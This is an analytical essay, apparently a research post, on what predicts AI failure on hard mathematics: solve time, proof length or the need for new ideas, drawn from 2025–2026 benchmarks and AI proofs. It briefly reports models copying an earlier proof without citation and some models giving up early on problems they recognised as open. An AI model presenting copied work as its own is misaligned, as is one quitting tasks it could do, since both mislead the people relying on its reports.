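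The lack of a written proof to follow doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it, probably because it already knew much of the mathematics. Accumulated random slips probably don't explain most failures either, because when Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times on 72 tasks, each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them.

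The stable results depended on feedback from Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 of the 72 tasks (about 60%) with all its tools, but only 4 (about 6%) when the researchers removed both ways of testing its code. This difference is comparable to the one in the simple model, where correcting nine errors in ten raises success on a 300-step task from 5% to 74%.

### When length is the better guide

Length should predict failure better than solve time when a system has learned the method, must carry it out without software, and all the steps are about equally easy for it. Long arithmetic by hand comes close to meeting these conditions. If the system can write a program, the length of the program is more relevant than the length of the calculation. For a formal proof, the best guide may be how much supporting theory is missing from the library, which an expert could estimate before running a model.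 AutoformBench has no human solve times, so it can't show how much better than solve time such an estimate would predict failure.

Length is harder to use as a predictor when nobody knows the solution. An expert can often estimate the length of a standard calculation, but not the number of steps in a proof that depends on an undiscovered argument.

When the method is known, AI systems can now reliably complete much longer tasks than the early puzzle results suggested. In the running-total test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add in one response with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2,176 for GPT-5. Under the simple model, Gemini makes about one error in 540 steps and GPT-5 about one in 10,000. The task is easier than most long proofs because the numbers can be added in any order, but both models date from 2025 and are well behind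 current systems.

The formal proofs from 2026 are a more demanding test. Astra's successful solutions had a median of 319 lines of added code, and the longest had 2,763. Arnal and colleagues also point to Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026. The theorem's original proof is more than 100 pages long.

Even on AutoformBench, 1,327 of 1,369 failed attempts ended because the model gave up before reaching the spending limit. If a model gave up before spending 10% of the budget, the researchers required it to continue. Astra gave up that early on 13 tasks and went on to solve 12 of them, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 134 and solved none. For some systems, then, failure on a long proof may result from stopping too early, but for others more time made no difference.

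## The need for new ideas

A system can carry out thousands of steps without a mistake and still fail because it never finds the one step the solution depends on. The mathematicians who read o3-mini's working thought this was its main weakness. A stronger version of their view is that AI systems fail whenever a problem needs a new idea, whether people take ten minutes or ten months to find it. A new idea here means a step that no standard technique for that kind of problem suggests. If this is right, human solve time is a poor predictor of AI failure because it doesn't show whether a problem needs a new idea.

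### Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO

The problem that the gold-medal systems failed in 2025 has a MOHS rating of 50, which Evan Chen has given to only two other IMO problems since 2000. The solver must find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column is left uncovered.

The obvious arrangement leaves one diagonal uncovered. The squares above it form a staircase with 2,024 rows, which takes one tile per row, and the squares below it form another, for a total of 4,048 tiles.

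On a 4 by 4 grid, leaving the diagonal uncovered takes six tiles, but another arrangement takes five. Its uncovered squares are in column 2 of the first row, column 4 of the second, column 1 of the third and column 3 of the fourth. One 2 by 2 tile covers the middle, and four tiles of two squares each fit around it like a pinwheel. The pattern extends to any grid whose side is a square number. Since 2025 = 45², the 2025 by 2025 grid takes 44² = 1,936 tiles of 45 by 45 and 176 smaller ones along the edges, for a total of 2,112.

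The solver also has to prove that no arrangement uses fewer. Listing the column number of each row's uncovered square, from top to bottom, gives a sequence that contains every number from 1 to 2025 once. Let a be the length of the longest increasing sequence that can be left after deleting entries, and b the length of the longest decreasing one. The number of tiles is at least 2025 + a + b − 3. For the diagonal, a is 2025 and b is 1, which gives 4,048 again. A theorem that Erdős and Szekeres published in 1935 implies that ab is at least 2025. So a + b is at least 90, and the number of tiles is at least 2,112.

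Olympiad contestants often know this theorem. The hard part is to use it in a new way, by seeing that a tiling problem involves increasing and decreasing sequences and then proving the bound that connects them.

MathArena's marking scheme gave a point for an arrangement with the right number of tiles, and no system earned any credit, so Epoch AI inferred that no language model found the right value. Five contestants had perfect scores that year, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), so at least five people solved the problem.

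Those five had 4.5 hours for problem 6 and two others. With a slope of 0.6, a system with a one-hour horizon would fail about three quarters of the problems that take people four hours, so solve time could also explain the failure. Epoch AI thought the problem needed creativity, a lot of abstraction and a long solution, and would have preferred a somewhat easier problem of the same character. Because the problem combined all three demands, nobody can tell which of them made the systems fail.

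A problem that Chen rated 35 is better evidence for the claim. Google's AlphaProof failed to solve it, although it had solved a problem rated 40, and the public version of Deep Think failed in all six of Epoch AI's attempts. Epoch AI's reviewer thought the problem required something like creativity, but described AlphaProof's solution to the one rated 40 as not very insightful. However, he was judging a single favourite problem, and he already knew that the systems had failed to solve it.

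### Perfect scores in 2026

At the next IMO, in July 2026, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 each solved every problem, scoring 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 contestants did the same. The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit answers within a time limit, without human help. The IMO's organisers graded the answers. The Straits Times also reported an informal test by the investor Deedy Das, in which four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 42.

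These results rule out the general claim that AI systems can't solve the hardest olympiad problems. They are weaker evidence about whether AI systems can solve problems that need new ideas. The number of perfect scores doesn't show whether the 2026 contest had a problem as unusual as the tiling question, because contestants can lose a perfect score on any of the six problems.

Even the hardest contests may not test for new ideas in the way research does. Daniel Litt said in an interview with Epoch AI that contest problems draw on a very constrained set of techniques, whereas a research mathematician may have to try anything. An AI system could learn to use those contest techniques in surprising ways without being able to develop a new one.

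### Controlling what a model has practised

Researchers can study the need for new ideas more systematically by controlling which problems a model trains on. In *OMEGA* (2025), Sun, Hu and colleagues generated problems from templates in fields such as algebra, geometry and combinatorics, trained Qwen models on some of them, and tested the models on problems that differed from the training set in one of three ways. The examples in this table are invented to illustrate these differences.

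| Test problems | Example, after practice at adding the numbers from 1 to 20 | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Harder versions of practised problems | Add the numbers from 1 to 200 | Clear |
| Combinations of separate skills | Add only the primes, after separate practice at recognising primes | Limited |
| Problems that need a different strategy | Add the numbers from 1 to a billion | Little or none |

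A problem can need a different strategy without having a long solve time. A person can't feasibly add the numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time, but pairing the first with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on gives half a billion pairs that each add up to 1,000,000,001. Somebody who sees this needs less time to find the total than somebody adding the numbers from 1 to 200 one at a time.

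The results support the claim that practice carries over poorly to problems that need a different approach. But the strategies were new only relative to the extra training. They may have appeared in the models' original training, and mathematicians already knew them. The experiment also didn't include human solve times, so it can't show whether novelty or time better predicts failure.

The altered MATH problems described earlier gave a similar result for stronger models, though the changes may also have made the problems harder for people. Both experiments date from 2025, so they don't show whether the systems of late 2026 have the same weakness.

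### First Proof

First Proof tested AI on research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. The first round, in February 2026, had ten lemmas, which are minor theorems that help prove a larger one. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, a team member, said the team wanted problems that required some originality and not just a mixture of standard techniques.

Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that in the team's own tests, AI models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. OpenAI thought six of its ten solutions were probably right, though mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of them. Its models had also received feedback from human experts, which the rules prohibited. The team did not officially grade outside entries, so the round has no reliable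 overall score.

Two of the ten problems show how hard it is to isolate the need for a new idea. The models solved two problems, but a nearly identical proof of one of them, problem 9, already existed. For problem 1, an archived copy of the author's website contained a sketch of the proof, but the models couldn't fill in the gaps. If the sketch was in their training data, they failed even with the main idea available.

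The second round, in June, was much better controlled. Ten researchers from different fields each contributed a question they had solved that had not appeared in the literature or online. The First Proof team ran four publicly available systems without human help, and 30 mathematicians assessed the answers. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that a system from ETH Zurich did best, solving six of the ten questions. The system used ChatGPT to write answers and a group of three chatbots to check and improve them. A team from UCLA came second, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro third, and a team from Princeton fourth.

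Three of the problems went unsolved by all of the systems. Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ETH team, said that in some cases the systems lacked one more critical and unexpected idea, which the human solution used to close the last gap. In others, they had the right overall approach but didn't work out all the details.

Lauren Williams of Harvard, who helped run First Proof, said it was unclear whether the unsolved problems were harder than the others. She thought they tended to be further from the existing literature, either in subject or in the ideas behind the proof. Problem 2, by contrast, was close to one that people had already solved. Several models adapted the earlier proof, in places copying its phrases line by line without citing it.

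Williams's explanation involves both familiarity and the need for new ideas, and we can't separate the two using First Proof. A problem in a little-studied field may need only methods that are routine to the few people who work there. The headline comparison with humans is also uneven, because the organisers chose problems that their authors had already solved. Ten other mathematicians attempting all ten questions might well have solved fewer than six.

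### VP versus VNP

By the autumn, AI systems were solving problems that many experts had expected to need new theory. One was Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, or matrix. For a 2 by 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both add up products that take one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives some of the products a minus sign. A 13 by 13 matrix has more than six billion such products, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

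Determinants can be computed without listing all the products, but Valiant conjectured that permanents have no such shortcut. His conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of every n by n matrix with a number of operations that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes it as a simpler variant of P ≠ NP that many experts thought they would have to settle first.

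Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs within hours of each other on November 23. Anthropic's proof shows that the circuit's size must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. No fixed power of n is enough, because nᵏ equals exp(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, on a first look, the two proofs seemed similar. Both use a highly nontrivial form of compression and finish with diagonalisation, which he called "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalisation constructs an object that differs from the first item on a list in one place, from the second in another, and so on, so it can't be on the list. If the proofs contain a new idea, it is probably in the compression.

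Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley developed to answer a closely related question. The AI systems found a more direct route. The similarity of the two proofs could mean that existing mathematics already made this route available. It could also reflect the similarity between models that Litt had noticed.

A result in algorithms from the same day involved less human direction than its author list suggests. Khanna, Putterman and Song found a method for building a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Earlier methods either relied on randomness or were very slightly slower. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas, which they verified and simplified. Aaronson added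 that his wife, also a computer scientist, had spent about two years on the problem. We therefore know who had the ideas, but not whether they were new techniques or new combinations of old ones.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the most important case, because many mathematicians had assumed that a proof would require new theory. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis says that, apart from a well-understood set, all the zeros lie on the vertical line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved this in November 2026 and released the proof in Lean.

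*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the argument in three stages. The first bounds certain sums over the primes up to x by a quantity that grows only slightly faster than the square root of x. The second shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would make those sums exceed the bound. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left as well. The second and third stages are well understood, so the difficulty lies in the bound.

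Part of the method for proving the bound comes from Stepanov's earlier proof of the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, the setting of the earlier point-counting example. Stepanov's method constructs a function that is zero at every point on the curve, as are many of its derivatives. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. The new proof makes up for this with a long chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another.

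Alpöge chose the general approach by steering the work towards a simpler problem he already understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of the chain. For primes up to x, the chain has about √x lifts. Both the method and the tool existed before, but using so many lifts to replace derivatives may well be a step that no standard technique suggests.

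When experts first discussed the November proof, they had not settled how much of it was new. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford compared it with OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement. He said the October proof used many things that people had toyed with but never put together, while the November proof seemed to him at first glance to have "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of the November proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques.

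In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to a brute-force search and thinks that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He mapped the steps of five Lean proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was the broadest. Its steps covered the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between them joined different fields. People had found three of the other four proofs.

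This is weak evidence that the proof only recombined known ideas. Zador says he is not a mathematician, and he assigned steps to fields automatically, partly from file names. The original code also contained many unnecessary developments, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic had cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000. If Zador's map includes the unnecessary developments, it overstates how many fields the proof needs.

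Mathematicians are now trying to extract the ideas. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page account that is still incomplete. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. That bound is part of the difficult first stage, where any new idea is most likely to be.

### Applying techniques and making them

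Litt told Epoch AI that using a technique and inventing one lie on a continuum, and that a new technique is arguably a hundred different things put together. In his own work, he very rarely has a brilliant idea that solves a problem at once. An idea that seems to arrive in the middle of the night usually follows months of thinking about the problem.

Litt saw time as one ingredient of new ideas, though he wasn't sure it was the only one. At that point, he thought models had not solved any problems that required creativity. He also thought the main obstacle to high-quality AI research in mathematics, as in other fields, was that models couldn't do tasks that take a person six months. When Greg Burnham suggested that these two views were in tension, Litt agreed.

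If Litt is right about time, solve time should become more useful on research problems. Months of human work would suggest that the solution needs a new technique, and systems would get better at finding new techniques as they learned to do longer tasks. The key idea in the tiling problem, connecting a puzzle with a known theorem, also fits his view. The time it took does not, because the five contestants with perfect scores found that connection within one session.

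Other mathematicians have looked for more than a long combination of known steps. In March 2026, Terence Tao said that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports. Abouzaid made a related criticism after the first round of First Proof, that the correct AI solutions had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics".

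Tao's two conditions are very different, because a proof could meet his standard by connecting existing fields, which recombines known mathematics without introducing a new concept. The many links between fields that Zador found in the Riemann proof could then count as evidence of a new idea, even though he presents them as the result of a broad search. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what to call the same kind of step.

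The difference matters more for theory building, which means developing concepts that explain why a whole class of statements is true. Hindustan Times gives the example of negative numbers, without which a calculator couldn't subtract three from two. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what it was. A system can evidently solve a famous problem before anyone gets an explanation from it. Theory building matters for predicting failure only if no proof exists without the new concepts, or if a system can't find one without them.

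### Judging novelty before there is a solution

The need for new ideas can help forecast failure only if people can recognise it before a system solves the problem. People have done this poorly over the past year. In October 2026, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Zador notes that the proof came five weeks later. Tao may still have been right that the proof needed a new connection, but Claude proved the hypothesis anyway.

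Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, did little better. According to Understanding AI, they gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The Millennium problems are seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a $1 million prize.

Experts also misjudged what was out of reach in computer science. Since the late 1960s, researchers had tried to find ω, the smallest exponent for which two n by n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^ω operations. OpenAI proved in November that ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Many of his colleagues had been confident that ω was 2.

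These are famous cases, and people are more likely to remember a wrong forecast about a problem AI has solved than a correct one about a problem it hasn't. But they show why novelty is hard to judge in advance. When experts say that a problem needs a new idea, they often mean that the approaches they know have failed. Somebody may still combine those approaches in an untried way, or bring in a result from a field the experts don't follow. Even the First Proof team, who had solutions to their own problems, didn't know that a proof of problem 9 already existed.

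An unpublished solution makes a fairer test possible. Mathematicians who contribute problems to First Proof could rate how unexpected the key step in their solution is before the systems run, and researchers could then compare the ratings with the failures. Even one round could be informative, because if three of ten problems go unsolved, someone choosing three at random has only a 1 in 120 chance of naming all three. Williams and Schmitt described what the unsolved problems had in common only after they knew the results, so their explanations still need this kind of test.

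For open problems, no such solution exists, and even a finished proof may not make its novelty obvious. OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication contained a second result that the company had not announced. This result, an intermediate step in the paper, was a lower bound on the number of logic gates a circuit needs to check whether a list contains duplicates. The bound grows faster than the length of the list, which researchers had been unable to prove for comparable problems since the early 1970s. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed the result while reading the paper. Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had seen its significance before publication.

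## How reliable human-time estimates are for research-level mathematics

Solve times for research-level mathematics are nearly always guesses. Few researchers have timed specialists on advanced problems, and open problems have no known solution, so they have no solve time to measure. METR's AIME times were also estimates, but they started from the length of a real exam. Research problems have no time limit, and sometimes only a handful of people know enough to attempt one.

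### How FrontierMath's authors rate difficulty

Authors and reviewers rate each FrontierMath problem for background, creativity and execution. Background is the level of training a solver needs. Creativity is the number of hours an expert would take to find the key ideas, and execution is the number of hours from there to the answer. A problem rated 6 for creativity and 2 for execution would take someone who already knows the field an estimated 8 hours.

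Rating background separately keeps the time spent learning a subject out of the estimate. Measuring creativity in hours is more questionable, because one expert may think of the key idea quickly while another never does.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduces a benchmark and reports that its problems typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Expert reviewers checked each problem's answer and difficulty ratings, and a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Reviewers are probably better at catching wrong answers than wrong time estimates, because they can confirm that a solution is correct by reading it, but have to imagine how long it would take to find.

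Very few people count as specialists on a given research-level problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, said that the problems he looked at were outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, thought that without a real expert, the best hope was somebody like a graduate student in a related field, working with AI and algebra software.

### What the MIT competition measured

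In 2025, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to test people on FrontierMath. About forty strong undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI. Seven problems were general questions for able undergraduates. The other sixteen were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, which Epoch AI chose to suit the participants' knowledge.

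The teams each solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, averaging 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, running at medium effort, solved five problems, or 22%. Together, the teams solved 35%, including all five that o4-mini solved. This pooled score favors the teams because it counts up to eight human attempts at each problem and only one by o4-mini. The average may understate human ability because no team had an expert in all four advanced fields.

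Epoch AI then adjusted the scores to match the full benchmark, which has a smaller share of research-level problems. This raised the average team score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37%, nearly twice the 19% it had scored on the full benchmark. The easier competition problems may have been unusually easy for their tier, which would make the adjusted human scores too high as well. Epoch AI's suggested human baseline of 30–50% is therefore very uncertain.

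The competition also couldn't show how long the unsolved problems would have taken. A problem that all eight teams failed might take one specialist five hours or five months. Each team of five had 22.5 hours of working time in total, less than one hour for each of the 23 problems. If a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours or days, the teams could not have finished most of the problems even with the right experts.

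Scoring also influenced which problems the teams spent time on. An advanced problem was worth two points and a general problem one, with an extra point for each field in which a team solved at least one problem. Epoch AI thought people might improve substantially with more time, citing research on machine-learning tasks where people kept making progress after AI systems had levelled off.

### Ten mathematicians and one problem

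Even with complete records of everybody's work, a problem can have several very different solve times. Suppose ten mathematicians try the same problem. One knows the trick and solves it in 1 hour, four solve it in 100 hours each, and five give up after 100 hours. The last column of the table shows the chance of success that the time-horizon formula gives for an AI system with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6.

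| Measure of solve time | Result | Predicted AI success |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest solver | 1 hour | 96% |
| Geometric mean of successful times | about 40 hours | 50% |
| Median successful time | 100 hours | 31% |
| Expected total until somebody succeeds | about 180 hours | 21% |

The geometric mean is the fifth root of 1 × 100⁴, or 39.8. The expected total is the average time needed to solve the problem if mathematicians from a large group with the same mix of abilities try it one after another. An attempt lasts 90.1 hours on average and succeeds half the time, so a solution takes two attempts on average, or 180.2 hours.

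Researchers have used versions of several of these measures. Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean for software, and METR's adjusted AIME times are meant to be expected totals. For open problems, Epoch AI asks about the mathematician most capable of solving them, which is closer to the fastest time. The lowest and highest figures in the table differ by 7.5 doublings, or more than four years of AI progress at the rate Kwa and colleagues measured for software, one doubling every seven months.

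The estimate in this example also depends on the five people who gave up. If each would have succeeded after 400 hours, the geometric mean for all ten would be 126 hours, about three times the figure for the successes alone. If they would never have succeeded, no finite number describes their solve time.

Who takes part matters just as much. If a researcher recruits from a group in which the trick is widely known, four of the five successful solvers might need 1 hour and the fifth 100. The geometric mean would then fall from 40 hours to 2.5, although the problem hasn't changed. A 4.5-hour limit would also lower the estimate for the original ten participants, because only the person who knew the trick would finish. The problem would then appear to take one hour and to be solvable by 10% of people.

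Many benchmark times come from a single solver, often the author. If one of ten mathematicians would solve a problem in 1 hour, four would take 100 hours, and five wouldn't solve it, the reported time would depend on who was picked. Authors aren't a random sample either, because they can only contribute a problem with a known answer if they have solved it, and they may choose one because they know a trick for it.

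### Litt's objection to solve time

Daniel Litt thinks solve time is a poor way to think about difficulty, partly because people are good at different things. He told Epoch AI that some mathematicians who are much better than he is overall probably couldn't prove his theorems in the same time. He doesn't know of anybody who could prove all the theorems he does. If he is right, replacing one expert with another changes which problems appear to take longest, as well as the time estimates themselves.

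The same issue arises on a smaller scale with contest problems. Litt expects professionals to take longer than top students on many IMO problems, so ratings based on professionals' times would make those problems seem harder than ratings based on students' times.

Researchers can use any method, including computer experiments, so estimating how long a problem will take depends on guessing which approach will work. Litt's suggestion to judge difficulty from the finished proof doesn't help with forecasts, which are made before the proof exists.

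Litt did mention that computational number theorists sometimes use the growth in computing power to forecast the year in which somebody will solve a problem, and he called these forecasts reasonably accurate. An example is finding three cubes that add up to a given whole number. People know roughly how much searching such a problem needs, so the main uncertainty is when computers will be fast enough. Nobody has that information about a problem that still lacks a method.

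### Forecasts for FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath's hardest tier is a test of forecasts based on human effort. Professors and postdocs wrote its 50 problems as short research projects, and Epoch AI suggested that some might remain "unsolved by AI for decades".

In May 2026, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues reported in *AI co-mathematician* that a Google DeepMind system had solved 23 of the 48 private problems. The system coordinates a team of Gemini agents that search the literature, write code and review each other's work. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the developers never saw them.

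How people ran the model made a large difference. The system is built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored only 19% in Epoch AI's standard test, which limits the number of tokens. The full system had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit. It solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, but failed two that at least one earlier system had solved.

Yang-Hui He, one of the mathematicians who wrote Tier 4, gives a longer history of the scores in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). In April 2025 they were indistinguishable from zero, and by October the best was about 10%. By summer 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached 90%, and the newest OpenAI models were slightly higher.

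The original forecast was only that some problems might remain unsolved for decades. A score of 90% leaves about five unsolved, and those could still take that long. But the amount of human work in the problems did not indicate that AI would solve most of them within about a year.

He also recalls a feeling when the lower tiers launched that AI would score below 5% on them for years, yet it reached 10–25% within months. Epoch AI made a more accurate forecast using AI scores. After the MIT competition, it expected AI to clearly exceed its 30–50% human baseline by the end of 2025. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* put the best score at 50% in the first half of 2026, so the forecast seems to have been only months early.

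Even a very high score can't determine the time horizon if the human times are guesses, because any error in the guess changes the horizon by the same factor. With a slope of 0.6, a system that solves 90% of a set of similar problems has a horizon about 13 times as long as their human solve time. That horizon is about 250 hours if Tier 4 problems take specialists 20 hours, and about 2,500 hours if they take 200.

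He concludes that AI can solve a well-defined research problem in any field 90% of the time. That claim goes too far, because Tier 4 problems have known solutions and each has a single exact number as its answer, while many research questions have neither.

### Riemann-Bench and the meaning of "weeks"

Riemann-Bench is a private set of 25 problems from Surge AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI. Mathematicians supplied the problems from their own research. In spring 2026, Garre, Knutsen and colleagues reported in *Riemann-bench* that the problems routinely took the mathematicians weeks to solve and that every AI model tested scored below 10%.

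The latest leaderboard from Surge AI's *Riemann-bench* has GPT-5.6 Sol at 74.4%, GPT-6 Astra at 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 69.6%. At first sight, AI went from failing nearly all these problems to solving most of them in a few months. But the scores of the older models rose too:

| Model | Score in the paper | Score on the later leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 33.6% |
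| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3% | 8% |

The main reason is probably that Surge AI removed a one-hour limit on each attempt. It also repeated the tests when the models' performance was more stable. The time limit seems to have been a serious constraint, although Garre and colleagues had described their tests as free of artificial constraints. The rise from GPT-5.2's 37.6% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 74.4% is the fairer measure of progress, and it is still large.

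Human times are vague as well. An expert estimated that one sample problem, which asks how many algebraic structures of a certain kind satisfy three conditions, would take 40 to 50 hours, or about one full-time week. An author who remembers spending weeks on a similar problem may mean calendar weeks that also included teaching and other research. If "weeks" means 45 hours for one author and 200 for another, the same label covers times that differ by more than a factor of four.

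Riemann-Bench could easily have measured human solve times. Before a problem enters the set, two other experts must each solve it without seeing the author's solution. Recording their hours would give two solve times for every problem. These times would still be too low for mathematicians in general, because the set excludes any problem the chosen experts can't solve.

### Erdős problems and years without an answer

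The number of years a problem has been open is easy to look up, so it is a tempting substitute for solve time. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected on a website 1,217 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and 652 of them were still unsolved in September 2026. Erdős died in 1996, so even the most recent are about 30 years old.

Some of these supposedly open problems had already been solved. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student at the University of Cambridge, posted what he thought was the first new solution to an Erdős problem found by an AI model on its own. A few hours later, somebody pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* also describes a search led by Google DeepMind through 700 problems listed as open, which solved four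 and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

Some open problems have received little attention. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that many never interested mathematicians much and turned out to need only modest effort. In January 2026, Litt expected AI to start solving "mildly interesting" conjectures, meaning ones that someone had stated in print and that someone, he hoped, had thought about for at least a few hours. A conjecture that meets this definition could stay open for forty years with less than a day's work behind it.

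How many years a problem stays open depends on both how often people attempt it and how hard it is. If people make n attempts per year and each succeeds with probability p, the expected wait for a solution is 1/(n × p) years. For example, an obscure problem that gets one serious attempt every ten years, each with a 50% chance of success, would have an expected wait of 20 years. A famous problem that gets ten attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance, would have the same expected wait, although each attempt is a hundred times less likely to succeed.

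The unit distance problem is relatively famous. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an answer that mathematicians generally believed. An OpenAI model disproved his conjecture in May 2026 with tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. The conjecture stood for 80 years partly because the problem is difficult, but it may also have lasted because few people knew both discrete geometry and algebraic number theory well enough to connect them. That is less of an obstacle for a model that has learned from both fields.

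A problem's open status can also directly affect how AI performs on it. Barreto and his friend Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that the answer was unknown, so they worded their prompts to make problems seem easier. When Epoch AI introduced a separate *FrontierMath* benchmark of open problems, it reported that models sometimes recognised a problem as open and gave up. A model could therefore fail an easy problem because the problem is known to be unsolved.

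To separate neglected problems from hard ones, Bloom selected 68 unsolved Erdős problems that he considered both significant and difficult. In the benchmark based on them, AI systems had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, in 15 and 16 hours of working time, and four other models solved none.

For comparison, a DeepMind agent had earlier solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5%, without this selection. A system with that success rate would still have about one chance in six of solving none of 68, so the comparison doesn't prove that Bloom's list is harder. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of Bloom's problems. It solved two of these reliably, one in all six attempts and the other in all four. It didn't solve the other 63, most of which it attempted two to five times each.

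Epoch AI reports Astra's failures alongside its successes, which AI companies often don't. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. Nobody had made progress on their main questions for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it spent that much on without success. Ten solved problems are little help in estimating AI's chance of solving the next one unless we know how many others it failed to solve.

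### Comparing guesses with results

*FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a benchmark Epoch AI introduced in early 2026, is one of the few places where mathematicians estimated solve times in advance. They guessed how long the most capable mathematician, working full time, would need to have a 50% chance of solving each problem. Their guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and the number of people who had made serious attempts ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. The mathematicians generally stressed that their time guesses might be no better than noise.

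Two problems that have since been solved had the same number of serious attempts behind them:

| | Hypergraph problem | M₂₃ problem |
|---|---|---|
| Guess for an expert | 1–3 months | 3–12 months |
| Serious attempts | 5–10 mathematicians | 5–10 mathematicians |
| Time open | about 7 years | nearly 40 years |
| Solved by | several AI models | a team using AI |

The hypergraph problem, from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, asks for large collections of overlapping sets that avoid a certain pattern. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* gives Brian's guess that a human would need 1–3 months to solve it. Barreto and Price obtained the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Three other models later solved it in one or two of four attempts each, while three slightly older models failed all four.

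Brian had already wondered whether the AI's approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. The guess of 1–3 months may therefore have been mostly for working out the details of an idea he already had. AI systems usually work for only hours or days, but the AI succeeded despite the much longer human estimate.

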